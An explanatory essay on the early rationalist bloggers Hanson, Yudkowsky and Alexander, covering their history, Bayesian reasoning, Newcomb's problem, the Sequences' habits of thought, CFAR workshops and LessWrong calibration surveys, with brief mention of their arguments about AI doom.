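# The early rationalist blogs and their long arguments for AI doom

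## Who were the early rationalist bloggers?

The rationalist community is a loose movement that formed on the internet in the late 2000s, first around the blog Overcoming Bias, then around the discussion site LessWrong and, from 2013, around Slate Star Codex. Its members set out to notice the mistakes that human minds make by default, and to make fewer of them. Most of its best-known essays came from Robin Hanson, an economist; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence; and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist. The bloggers relied heavily on experiments, mostly from psychology, about how reasoning goes wrong, unlike the philosophers also called rationalists, such as Descartes and Leibniz, who held that reason can reach important truths without help from experience.

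Outsiders often know the community for Yudkowsky's lengthy argument that a sufficiently capable AI would probably kill everyone. That argument and his essays on clear thinking share a history that began before any of the blogs.

### Mailing lists and an institute

In the 1990s, people interested in radical technology met on email lists. One of these, the Extropians list, attracted transhumanists, who hope to use technology to lengthen life and enhance human abilities. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a browsable archive, the list's notable members included Hanson, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later directed a research institute at Oxford. Years later, the three also shared a blog.

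Yudkowsky was a teenager for most of that decade. He left middle school because of chronic illness and never attended high school or college. At seventeen he wrote "Staring into the Singularity", an essay about the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than anyone can predict. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 6 February 2000 as the date of the first message on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list on superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. On 27 July of that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

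The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the organisation has called itself since 2013, was founded to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to its history page. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would not necessarily share human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves it. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile profile in the New Statesman, remarks on how dramatically Yudkowsky has changed his mind. It is to his credit that he gave up a project he had built his life around because he found a flaw in it, but he was very sure of himself both before and after.

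Yudkowsky's effort to teach people to reason came out of the same project. LessWrong's page on its own history says he grew frustrated on SL4 because the people he argued with could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), failed, and went back to AI research. When that moved too slowly, he decided to train the researchers he needed. The plan was already forming in April 2003, when, according to Timelines, he told the list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. So the essays that later drew in readers with no interest in AI began partly as a way to recruit AI researchers, which explains why AI keeps turning up in essays about other subjects.

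SL4 was a poor place to explain the basics. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and wrote that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again.

### Overcoming Bias

A blog in 2006 was a website of dated entries, or posts, with the newest at the top. Anyone could start one for little or no money, and most bloggers had no editor or publisher. Readers commented under each post, and the author often replied the same day. Posts linked to one another, so a writer could build on an old argument without repeating it. Yudkowsky relied on such links more than most. He warned readers that his posts were heavily interdependent and suggested they read them in order.

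LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* dates the first posts on the blog of that name to 20 November 2006. In his opening post, Hanson asked how people can better believe what is true, given that their minds are prone to overconfidence, wishful thinking, and assuming they have already corrected for both. He allowed open comments on most posts, but he chose who could post, moderated what they wrote, and asked would-be contributors to email him a thoughtful essay first. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, sponsored the site without endorsing the opinions on it.

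At first Hanson avoided the word "blog". Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery* quotes him as saying that "forum" suggested scholars talking mainly to each other while others listened in, and "blog" suggested writing for the public. He wanted some of both. In Overcoming Bias' *Contributors*, he asked his fellow authors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience, because most readers would leave if they saw only formal epistemology.

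Three days after Overcoming Bias launched, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on a transhumanist blog, named Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders. The group then grew to include people who weren't transhumanists. *Misc Meta*, a housekeeping post, lists eight people with ten or more contributions, including the statistician Andrew Gelman. Hanson writes on the site's *About* page that a few dozen people contributed, but two of them wrote most of the posts.

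Hanson was then in his late forties. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he is an associate professor of economics there, with master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Some of that early research was on AI. Among economists he is best known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In his writing he likes to ask what selfish purpose a respectable habit might serve, and he discusses any subject in the same detached tone. That detachment has drawn criticism, as when journalists at several publications attacked a 2018 post in which he compared unequal incomes with unequal access to sex.

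Yudkowsky wrote faster and more passionately. He published every day from August 2007 until the spring of 2009 because he suspected that a daily deadline would speed him up, as he explains on his page *Overcoming Bias* (2008, later updated). Rationalists call the resulting essays, which he arranged in series to be read in order, the Sequences. In a comment on Alexander's post *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), he called them a "massive braindump" and wrote that his main fear had been failing to keep up the pace. He guessed that about 60% of the ideas were standard in at least one academic field, that a reader could find another 25% well developed elsewhere with some hard searching, and that 15% were original. He offered these rough figures while arguing with people who thought he had only popularised other people's work.

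Yudkowsky's manner put some readers off early. In an August 2007 comment on the economics site Econlib (2007), the economist Barkley Rosser applauded Hanson's efforts but wrote that Yudkowsky could be "especially arrogant and biased". He also found Yudkowsky provocative and clearly very smart.

### The AI question

A few terms recur in these writers' work on AI. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" instead, and according to MIRI, "alignment" came into use more than a decade after he first saw the problem.

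AI doom is the view that superintelligence is likely to kill humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. A person's p(doom) is the probability they put on that outcome, and Yudkowsky's is near 100%. A New York Times reporter who profiled him in 2025, in an article that also ran as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%. In a 2022 post quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. A p(doom) is a judgement, because there is no record of past superintelligences to calculate it from. Two people who give the same number may also mean different things by it, since one may assume that development continues unchecked while the other allows for the chance that governments stop it.

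Yudkowsky and Hanson, who founded Overcoming Bias and were its two main authors, never agreed about how AI would develop. They debated it in a long series of posts in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected a slower change spread across many machines and firms. Hanson, unlike Yudkowsky, had a career in research programming, so his doubts are hard to attribute to ignorance of computers. The community's most famous belief was therefore in dispute on its first blog, before LessWrong existed.

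### LessWrong, and the writers who left it

By early 2009 the topics on Overcoming Bias had drifted apart, and Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where his old posts became the first content. LessWrong's history page and Timelines both date the move to February. Alexander, writing for the fifth anniversary, first remembered 11 March and then settled on about 5 March. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog and has largely remained so, though Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him for a time in 2012 so that he could work on a book.

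LessWrong ran on Reddit-style software that let readers vote posts and comments up or down, and its members wrote much of the material. In a review of its work in 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Singularity Institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and noted that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

Scott Alexander joined soon after the site opened, under the username Yvain. Scott and Alexander are his first and middle names; he left off his surname for privacy. According to the entry on him at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time), he studied philosophy, graduated from medical school in Cork, Ireland, in 2012, and trained in psychiatry in Michigan. He had read nearly every comment on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and he recalls in his anniversary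 post that the Sequences shocked and excited him even though he already had a philosophy degree with high honours. Five years later, they looked to him like a very well-written Philosophy 101, which he took as a sign of how much he had absorbed. One commenter under the post wondered whether the ideas had been ordinary all along.

Around 2013 many of the leading writers stopped posting on LessWrong. According to the site's history page, this was partly because members had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and now met in person, Yudkowsky's institute had enough support for him to return to AI research, and prominent authors wanted blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was on topic. Will Newsome, an early member, wrote under Alexander's post that closed chat channels had become a primary medium for his circle because talking to a large audience was slow and tedious. Alexander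 opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and put most of his writing there. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, activity on the older site was a fraction of what it had been, and Bloom (2019) recalls in *A brief history of LessWrong* that some people declared it dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka took over the administration in 2017 and relaunched the site late that year on new software, with full-time developers in place of volunteers, and activity then recovered.

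Slate Star Codex ended more abruptly, in June 2020, when Alexander deleted all 1,557 posts because a New York Times reporter planned to print his surname. In *Statement on New York Times Article* he explains that he feared for his safety and thought it bad for patients to know their psychiatrist's daily thoughts. The newspaper said publicly that it tries to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can about influential people. He restored the posts within weeks. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) reports that he left his employer to set up his own psychiatric practice, then in January 2021 started a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name. The Times article followed in February, and he disputed much of it.

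His own account of the affair, *Still Alive*, is a fair sample of his writing. It is long, funny and angry, but he also apologises to the newspaper for giving it too little warning and concedes that anonymity "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". Alexander has never worked in the technology industry, though many of his readers do. On AI he came to agree more with Yudkowsky than with Hanson, but he is much less certain than Yudkowsky.

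### Who counts as a rationalist

The rationalist community has no membership list. People who call themselves rationalists have usually read a good part of the Sequences or of Alexander's blogs, and many go to local meetups or have friends who do. Some prefer "aspiring rationalist" because "rationalist" alone sounds like a boast. Others, who share the community's interests but have doubts about the group, call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist".

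Hanson helped start rationalist blogging, yet he has publicly worried about rationalists banding together. A writer at Econlib teased him for this, pointing out that he was holding Overcoming Bias meetups in cities around the world. The writer argued that a group can make its members more accurate if it requires them to bet on their beliefs or drop them.

Rationalism also overlaps with neighbouring movements, and many rationalists are effective altruists. Alexander, who had reason to credit rationalists with starting effective altruism, wrote in 2014 that the founders of the main effective charity groups had instead come to LessWrong from charity work. Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, group rationalism with six related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The others include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that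 the far future should weigh heavily in present choices).

People argue about who counts as a rationalist because the answer affects how much credit and blame the movement gets. If everyone who worries about AI counts, the movement looks enormous and critics can hold it responsible for a great deal, but it looks like a hobby if only LessWrong regulars do. The most workable test is whether someone belongs to, or closely reads, the circle around Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. By that test, Hanson is a rationalist regardless of his opinion of the group, while a machine-learning researcher who fears AI but has never read the blogs is not.

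## What did these writers mean by rationality?

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, posted on LessWrong in March 2009, Yudkowsky gave the word two meanings. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He wanted a more useful meaning than the everyday one, since people who call a belief rational often mean only that they agree with it. Hanson and Alexander also wanted accurate beliefs, but they had different ideas about what usually prevents them.

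### Maps and winning

Yudkowsky explains the first definition by comparing beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. Someone who looks around a room forms a picture of where the furniture is. If the picture includes a bookcase that isn't there, she will be disappointed when she goes to fetch a book. Her map can become more accurate without her ever being certain of it, so the comparison shows the difference between how well a belief fits the world and how strongly someone holds it.

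Yudkowsky sometimes called the second kind of rationality "winning". This doesn't mean beating other people, since most of us value other people's welfare. Someone who cares about a child on the railway tracks wins by saving the child, even at some risk to herself. Nor does it mean suppressing emotion like Mr Spock in Star Trek. Yudkowsky counted hunches and instincts among the things that can be more or less accurate.

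Yudkowsky's slogan that rationalists should win came from a puzzle he discussed in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). A superintelligence called Omega offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction and left, and it was right about all 100 earlier players. Yudkowsky wrote that most decision theorists would take both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. He would take only the second box, because the people who do that leave with a million. He thought it was bad reasoning to call yourself more rational than someone else when the only thing you envied about them was their choice.

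The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by what it causes from now on or by how people who choose that way tend to fare. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher criticising a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defends the first test. He concludes that taking both boxes is rational even when they are transparent, though almost everyone who does so gets only $1,000. The puzzle shows that Yudkowsky ranked results above methods. He wrote that if Bayesian reasoning ever did systematically worse than some alternative, it would have to "go out the window".

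In *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, from April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using the slogan because readers thought he was promising that rationalists would succeed at everything. He had meant that if people you consider irrational keep beating you in a predictable way, you should reconsider what you call rational. One reader objected that a good bet can still lose, so a rational person can only maximise expected success. Another replied that people use this excuse to defend their failed plans. Both have a point, and it takes a long run of results to tell bad luck from bad judgement. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, called the shortened slogan "a bit of a trap".

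### Why probability theory and decision theory?

You need a standard to call a belief or choice irrational. Yudkowsky took his from experimental psychologists, who use probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. Some people in their experiments judge it more likely that a man called Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that he plays jazz. This can't be right, because every accountant who plays jazz is also a person who plays jazz.

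The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them can be led into bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that Bill is a jazz-playing accountant but only a 20% chance that he plays jazz, and she is willing to bet at those odds. A bookmaker sells her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Bill is a jazz-playing accountant, and buys from her, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Bill plays jazz. If Bill is a jazz-playing accountant, the payouts cancel. If he plays jazz but isn't an accountant, she owes a dollar. If he doesn't play jazz, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 20 cents in every case.

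Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives the general result that anyone who will take either side of any bet must follow the probability axioms to avoid guaranteed losses. Real people can refuse to bet, which weakens the argument. It also applies only to inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is sure that the moon is made of cheese, and whose other beliefs all fit with that, can avoid guaranteed losses, though she would still lose bets about what the moon is made of.

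Decision theory combines the probabilities with values. *The Bayesian Mindset* uses the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and would refund a $500 air fare. If there is a 1% chance of needing it, the insurance is worth 1% of $500, or $5, which is less than its $10 price. Yudkowsky never thought people could run their lives like this. He compared doing the full calculations for real problems to predicting the stock market from the movements of quarks, and said this was why LessWrong needed to be a whole site rather than a page of axioms.

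### Bayes' theorem, worked through

The rationalists cared about Bayes' theorem more than any other part of probability theory. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* starts with a medical problem in which 1% of women aged forty who go for routine breast screening have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

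Yudkowsky says only about 15% of doctors get this right, and most guess between 70% and 80%. The problem is easier to work through by counting people in a group of 10,000 women than by using percentages.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive result, 80 (7.8%) have cancer. The test is fairly good, but healthy women outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false positives than true ones. Most of the doctors had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive (80%) with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer (7.8%). When researchers gave doctors the numbers as counts of women, 46% got the right answer.

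Bayes' theorem does the same sum in general form. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H given E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. For the screening test, the formula gives (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), or about 7.8% again.

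Rationalists call the move from 1% to 7.8% updating. The new evidence shifts the old estimate rather than replacing it, and the posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a second, independent test that detects 90% of cancers and gives false alarms for 5% of healthy women. If the same woman also tests positive on this test, her chance of having cancer rises from 7.8% to about 60%.

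How far to update a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Rain nearly always makes the grass wet, but wet grass is weak evidence of rain if a sprinkler runs every morning. People tend to check whether the evidence fits their theory and forget to check how well it fits the alternatives.

### Belief and frequency

Frequentists and Bayesians, the two sides of an old argument in statistics, would both accept the 7.8%, because researchers can count women with and without cancer. Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians, including Yudkowsky, define it as how strongly a person should expect something, given what she knows.

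In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Yudkowsky uses a coin to illustrate the difference between frequentist and Bayesian views of probability. You flip a coin that you know is biased, though not in which direction, and cover it with your hand. His frequentist refuses to give heads a probability of one half, because a biased coin doesn't land heads half the time. His Bayesian says one half, because she has no more reason to expect heads than tails. A robot with sharp eyes might watch the flip and predict the result with 90% accuracy. The Bayesian and the robot assign different probabilities to the same flip because they know different things about it.

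Yudkowsky took this view largely from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency in the thing itself. This Bayesian view lets people assign a p(doom), which a strict frequentist view rules out because the century can't be repeated to count the outcomes. It doesn't guarantee that any particular p(doom) is a good estimate.

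### Hanson's suspicion

Hanson was more interested in motives than in arithmetic mistakes. A bias, in his sense, is an error that leans in a predictable direction, and he suspected that many biases persist because they are socially useful. His paper with Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, came out two years before Overcoming Bias began and thanks Yudkowsky for comments. It cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Such beliefs can be useful. A salesman who sincerely admires his product sells more of it, and he is more convincing if he doesn't realise why he admires it. So Yudkowsky's two kinds of rationality can conflict, since a false belief may help someone get what he wants.

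Cowen and Hanson's main evidence is that people keep disagreeing. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start from the same priors, and who each know the other's opinion (and know that the other knows it, and so on), can't hold different opinions. The paper illustrates this with two witnesses to a speeding car. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary considers John honest and about as observant as she is, his opinion is evidence to her, and she has no reason to prefer her first impression just because it's hers. They should trade estimates until they agree. Mary also shouldn't be able to predict which way John's next estimate will differ from hers, because if she could, he would be ignoring something she had told him.

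Real arguments are nothing like this. Cowen and Hanson think this is because each person assumes that he reasons better than others, while criticising everyone else for the same assumption. They call most disagreement dishonest in this sense, though the people involved rarely know it. To estimate how many people are free of the fault, they suppose that one person in 10,000 is, and that two billion people each have a hundred long conversations. About a thousand pairs should then no longer disagree in this way, but Cowen and Hanson knew of none. They admit that the estimate is crude, and it depends on such people being able to recognise each other. Aumann's proof also needs the shared priors, and theorists disagree about whether rational people must share them. Cowen and Hanson avoid that dispute by asking only whether people meet the standards they apply to others.

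If people have motives to fool themselves, telling them about bias may not help much, which is one reason Hanson put his hopes in institutions such as the prediction markets he is known for. In these markets, a price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 30%. People who know better can profit by trading until the price moves, while those who are only showing off lose money.

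Hanson later softened his view of disagreement. In *On Disagreement, Again* he gives the example of his wife telling him at night that he is snoring. He denies it, but she can reasonably ignore him because he is half asleep. He now thinks that someone with no special expertise may reject a consensus if they can point to a strong and specific way the subject impairs most people's thinking, such as pressure to hold the respectable opinion. He warns against simply presuming that everyone else is not thinking properly.

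### Alexander's charity

Alexander put Bayes' theorem at the head of his blog with the words "all else is commentary", as a scornful critic points out in *Bayes is Out-Dated, and You’re Doing it Wrong*. He rarely used it to calculate anything. His readers mostly learned from him how to treat opponents and how to read research. When a view seemed too stupid for any sane person to hold, he advised them to suspect that they hadn't understood it yet. Hanson looks for the motive behind an opinion, while Alexander is more likely to ask what the person who holds it has seen that he hasn't. A charitable reader risks debating a better argument than the one his opponents are making.

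Alexander was less charitable to studies. He taught readers to distrust a single striking result, look for all the other studies on the same question, and wonder how many failures went unpublished. One of his favourite cases was research on psychic powers, which keeps producing positive results from experiments that look respectable. He doesn't believe in psychic powers, so he took this as a sign that ordinary scientific methods let false findings through in other fields too. As in the screening problem, if few of the ideas scientists test are true, a good share of the positive results will be false alarms.

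### Where do the hypotheses and priors come from?

The screening problem is easy because it supplies the two possibilities, a prior and the test's error rates. Outside textbooks, the hard part is working out what the possibilities are and how likely each one was to begin with, and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply either. David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI from MIT, makes this objection in a series of essays. He thinks probability is a small part of thinking well, and that most of the work is finding a good way to frame the problem.

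Yudkowsky knew about both gaps. In his essay on Bayes' theorem, he first answers the question of where priors come from with a joke, "Never ask that question". His serious answer is that priors can be right or wrong like any other belief and that studies can check them, which works for a prior like the rate of breast cancer. On missing hypotheses, his example is Newton's theory of gravity, which made correct predictions for two centuries. Those predictions fitted Einstein's theory just as well, but nobody had thought of it yet. He writes that a theory's successes can never quite prove it, because "we can't range over all possible alternative explanations".

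The rationalists offer several answers about how to choose priors. According to Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Jaynes held that each state of information has only one correct prior. Hanson argues that you should distrust a prior you hold only because of who you happen to be. Others point to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every computer program that could have produced the evidence and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would determine both the hypotheses and their priors, but LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* calls it "impossible to use directly".

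Yudkowsky's fullest reply is *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), which quotes a Twitter exchange with Chapman. Chapman describes rationalism as the belief in "one weird trick to correct thinking". Yudkowsky answers that Bayes' theorem is a law, and that Chapman has mistaken it for a recipe. He compares it to the fact that every maze you can get through has a shortest path, even if you have no map and the wisest thing to do is keep your left hand on the wall. If you know that a shortest path exists, you know you could do better, and you may decide to make a map. Likewise, nobody can get more out of a piece of evidence than Bayes' theorem allows, whatever method they use. Chapman wonders whether it is good to have an ideal that people can't reach even in principle.

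Yudkowsky is right that an ideal can be useful without being a set of instructions, and Julia Galef, who co-founded an organisation that ran rationality workshops, made a similar point to Chapman. But this doesn't answer the practical objection that someone with the wrong list of hypotheses may update flawlessly on the evidence and never find out that the list is wrong.

The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one doctor starts by giving a patient a 1% chance of having cancer and another gives the same patient 10%. After positive results on the screening test and on Yudkowsky's invented second test, their estimates are 60% and 94%. The third test in his essay is 3.5 times as likely to come back positive if the patient has cancer as if they don't, and a positive result raises the estimates to 84% and 98%. With enough tests, the doctors would agree. Nobody can run a series of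 tests on whether superintelligence will kill everyone, so two careful Bayesians can start far apart on that question and still disagree after considering the evidence.

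## Which habits of thought did the Sequences teach, and did they work?

Yudkowsky wanted readers of the Sequences to use Bayesian probability theory in everyday arguments and decisions, so he broke it into habits that seldom require working out a posterior probability. He usually gave each habit its own essay. Within a few years other people were teaching the habits in person, and some members of the movement had begun to check whether they helped.

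### Habits for checking your own beliefs

In "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)", Yudkowsky tells readers to ask of any belief what they expect to see if it is true and, better still, what they expect not to see. Two people may argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, but both would expect a recorder left by the tree to capture the same thing, so they don't disagree about what happened. A belief can meet Yudkowsky's standard even if it is about something nobody sees. For example, you need beliefs about gravity to predict that a bowling ball dropped from a 120-metre building will hit the ground about five seconds later. His example of a useless belief comes from an imaginary English class, where students learn that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation". The students can pass a quiz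 on this, but they have no idea what to expect from the novels.

One commenter thought that requiring beliefs to "pay rent" in predictions amounted to verificationism. Verificationists, who were influential in the early twentieth century, tied the truth of a claim to the observations it predicts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that science discovers how the world really is. Yudkowsky replied that many beliefs may be true without evidence, but that nobody can tell them apart from the far more numerous false ones that also lack it. Other readers argued for years about whether pure mathematics pays rent. The habit is good for catching empty claims, even if it isn't a complete theory of truth.

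"Your Strength as a Rationalist" is about the faint sense that an explanation is forced. Yudkowsky wants readers to stop when they feel it, because it may mean that something they believe is false. One LessWrong member thought they were flying on Thursday, then got an email on Tuesday telling them to prepare for their flight "tomorrow". They didn't question it, and missed the plane.

People who set out to question their own beliefs often go over the objections they already know how to answer. In "Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points", Yudkowsky tells them to look for the objection they would rather not think about. Anna Salamon, who went on to teach these habits, describes a complaint that she and her colleagues hadn't told people enough about a training camp. She started listing reasons why they couldn't have done better, and could consider the complaint only after she pictured a world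 in which it was fair and what she would do differently there.

### Habits for arguing with other people

"Taboo Your Words" is named after a party game in which players describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. The essay advises readers stuck in an argument over a word to drop the word and say what they mean. Without the word "sound", one person arguing about the tree would say that it makes vibrations in the air, the other would say that no brain hears anything, and both would be right. The technique also works on private worries. Salamon advised someone who kept wondering whether they were "trying to do the right thing" to leave out "trying" and describe what their thoughts were doing.

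In "Politics Is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky advised writers to keep current politics out of their examples, because he thought people treat political arguments as soldiers and defend every one on their own side. He objected to a standard puzzle in AI research. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is he a pacifist? The puzzle is meant to teach logic, but it gives Republicans a reason to feel insulted and turns other readers' attention to Nixon. For points that were themselves political, Yudkowsky suggested a historical example such as Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

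People often say they are certain when they only mean that they can't imagine being wrong. "Infinite Certainty" asks them to state their confidence as a number. Being 99.99% sure of something implies you could make ten thousand equally confident claims and get only about one wrong. Yudkowsky also tells readers never to assign a probability of 0% or 100%, because no finite amount of evidence could justify either.

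People who state probabilities can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Alexander checked his calibration in public, attaching probabilities to a list of predictions each year and scoring them at the end. A blogger at Econlib (2017) wrote that such scrupulousness "does approach the divine", though a reader suspected that Alexander was just learning to make fewer predictions. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since anyone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin will be perfectly calibrated.

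The habit of betting on disagreements comes more from Hanson than from the Sequences, but it follows from the first essay, where Yudkowsky tells readers arguing over facts to keep in mind exactly which expectations differ. When someone worried that rationality training might be fake, Michael Smith, one of the trainers, asked them to name a result they would predict and he wouldn't. If neither person can think of one, there is nothing to bet on and perhaps no disagreement. If they can, a bet discourages exaggeration, as Hanson's prediction markets do. Betting is less useful for questions that take decades to settle, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

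### The checklist and the workshops

In 2012, Salamon turned the habits into CFAR's *Checklist of Rationality Habits* for people coming to a training programme. They could use it as a "wish-list" and check over the next year whether they were picking the habits up. Readers of a version posted on LessWrong could mark when they had last used each habit, from "today/yesterday" to "never".

Many of the examples are about small personal decisions. Salamon's brother was wondering whether to leave his college friends in Santa Barbara for a better-paid programming job in Silicon Valley. He imagined already having the job and asked himself whether he would take a $70,000 pay cut to move back. He wouldn't, so he knew that part of his reluctance was only a preference for staying put. Yudkowsky had bought a $1,400 mattress that didn't help him sleep and that he couldn't return. He reminded himself that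 the money was gone whatever he did next, and that better sleep was worth as much as before. Salamon noticed that she pictured everything that could go wrong each time she sent an email, so she trained herself to smile when she pressed "Send", and then put off her emails much less.

Salamon, Smith, Julia Galef and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012 as a spin-off from Yudkowsky's institute. By its own count, it held about 60 workshops before early 2020, typically lasting four days. Participants, mostly in their twenties, took classes and practised the techniques on problems from their own lives, often work problems. They were taught to spend five minutes, timed by a clock, trying to solve any important problem they noticed. They also learned to plan for obstacles before starting a project and to treat their emotions as a source of information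 and motivation. They spent much of the workshop talking to each other.

Many participants loved the CFAR workshops. In *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*, one calls the event "totally awesome", but adds that this isn't strong evidence that it achieved its goals. Jennifer Kahn, who attended a workshop for the New York Times Magazine, found the techniques useful for changing her own habits, but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. At the end of 2016, CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the thinking of people who work to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, the problem that Yudkowsky had started with and come back to in the Sequences.

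### Alexander's doubts

Alexander, himself part of the movement, made the first well-known attempt to measure the benefits in a 2009 post on "extreme rationality", his term for whatever the blogs taught beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. Another member had asked readers what they had gained from it, and only a handful had answered, mostly with nothing very practical. Alexander said he had gained a great deal of clarity but could think of no practical benefit except an interest in evolutionary psychology that helped him socially. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1.

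He had several explanations. Most people already think fairly well about things that affect them directly, such as their business, and save their wild ideas for politics and religion. Many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning, just as pool players don't solve equations before a shot. He put most weight on weakness of will, because a good decision is useless if it isn't carried out. He also suggested that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or so and note how often a technique from the blogs might have changed one. He had tried this for a few days and found that it almost never happened.

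This evidence came from one man and a few volunteers, with no comparison group, and the 0.1 was a guess. Still, people who have spent months on a subject usually overstate its benefits, so a short list from enthusiasts suggests the benefits were small. One commenter replied that nearly everyone makes predictably bad decisions, such as trying to persuade others by explaining what they want themselves, and that training ought to help. Another answered that someone who had read only that comment would probably do better on its examples than someone who had read everything else on both blogs.

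### Were the readers calibrated?

LessWrong's annual surveys offered a larger test. The 2012 survey had 1,195 participants. One question asked them to guess the year Thomas Bayes was born (1701) and to estimate the chance that they were within 20 years. Among the 118 people who put their chances at around 50%, 17% were right. Among the 33 who said about 80%, 36% were right. Alexander, who ran the survey, called the results atrocious. He found that about 210 members who had been around for at least two years and had earned some approval from other readers did just as badly.

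A single question can't tell us much about whether people are overconfident, however many of them answer it. Bayesian statistics seems modern, so a sensible person might well guess too late a date for Bayes, and a thousand sensible people would then make the same mistake. On a question where the obvious guess happens to be correct, the same people would look underconfident.

The next survey to be analysed in detail had ten calibration questions. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 1,503 people took part. A LessWrong member later examined the 1,141 who had answered all ten questions properly, adding up each person's stated probabilities to get their expected number of correct answers and comparing that with the actual number.

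| Group | People | Expected correct | Actually correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |
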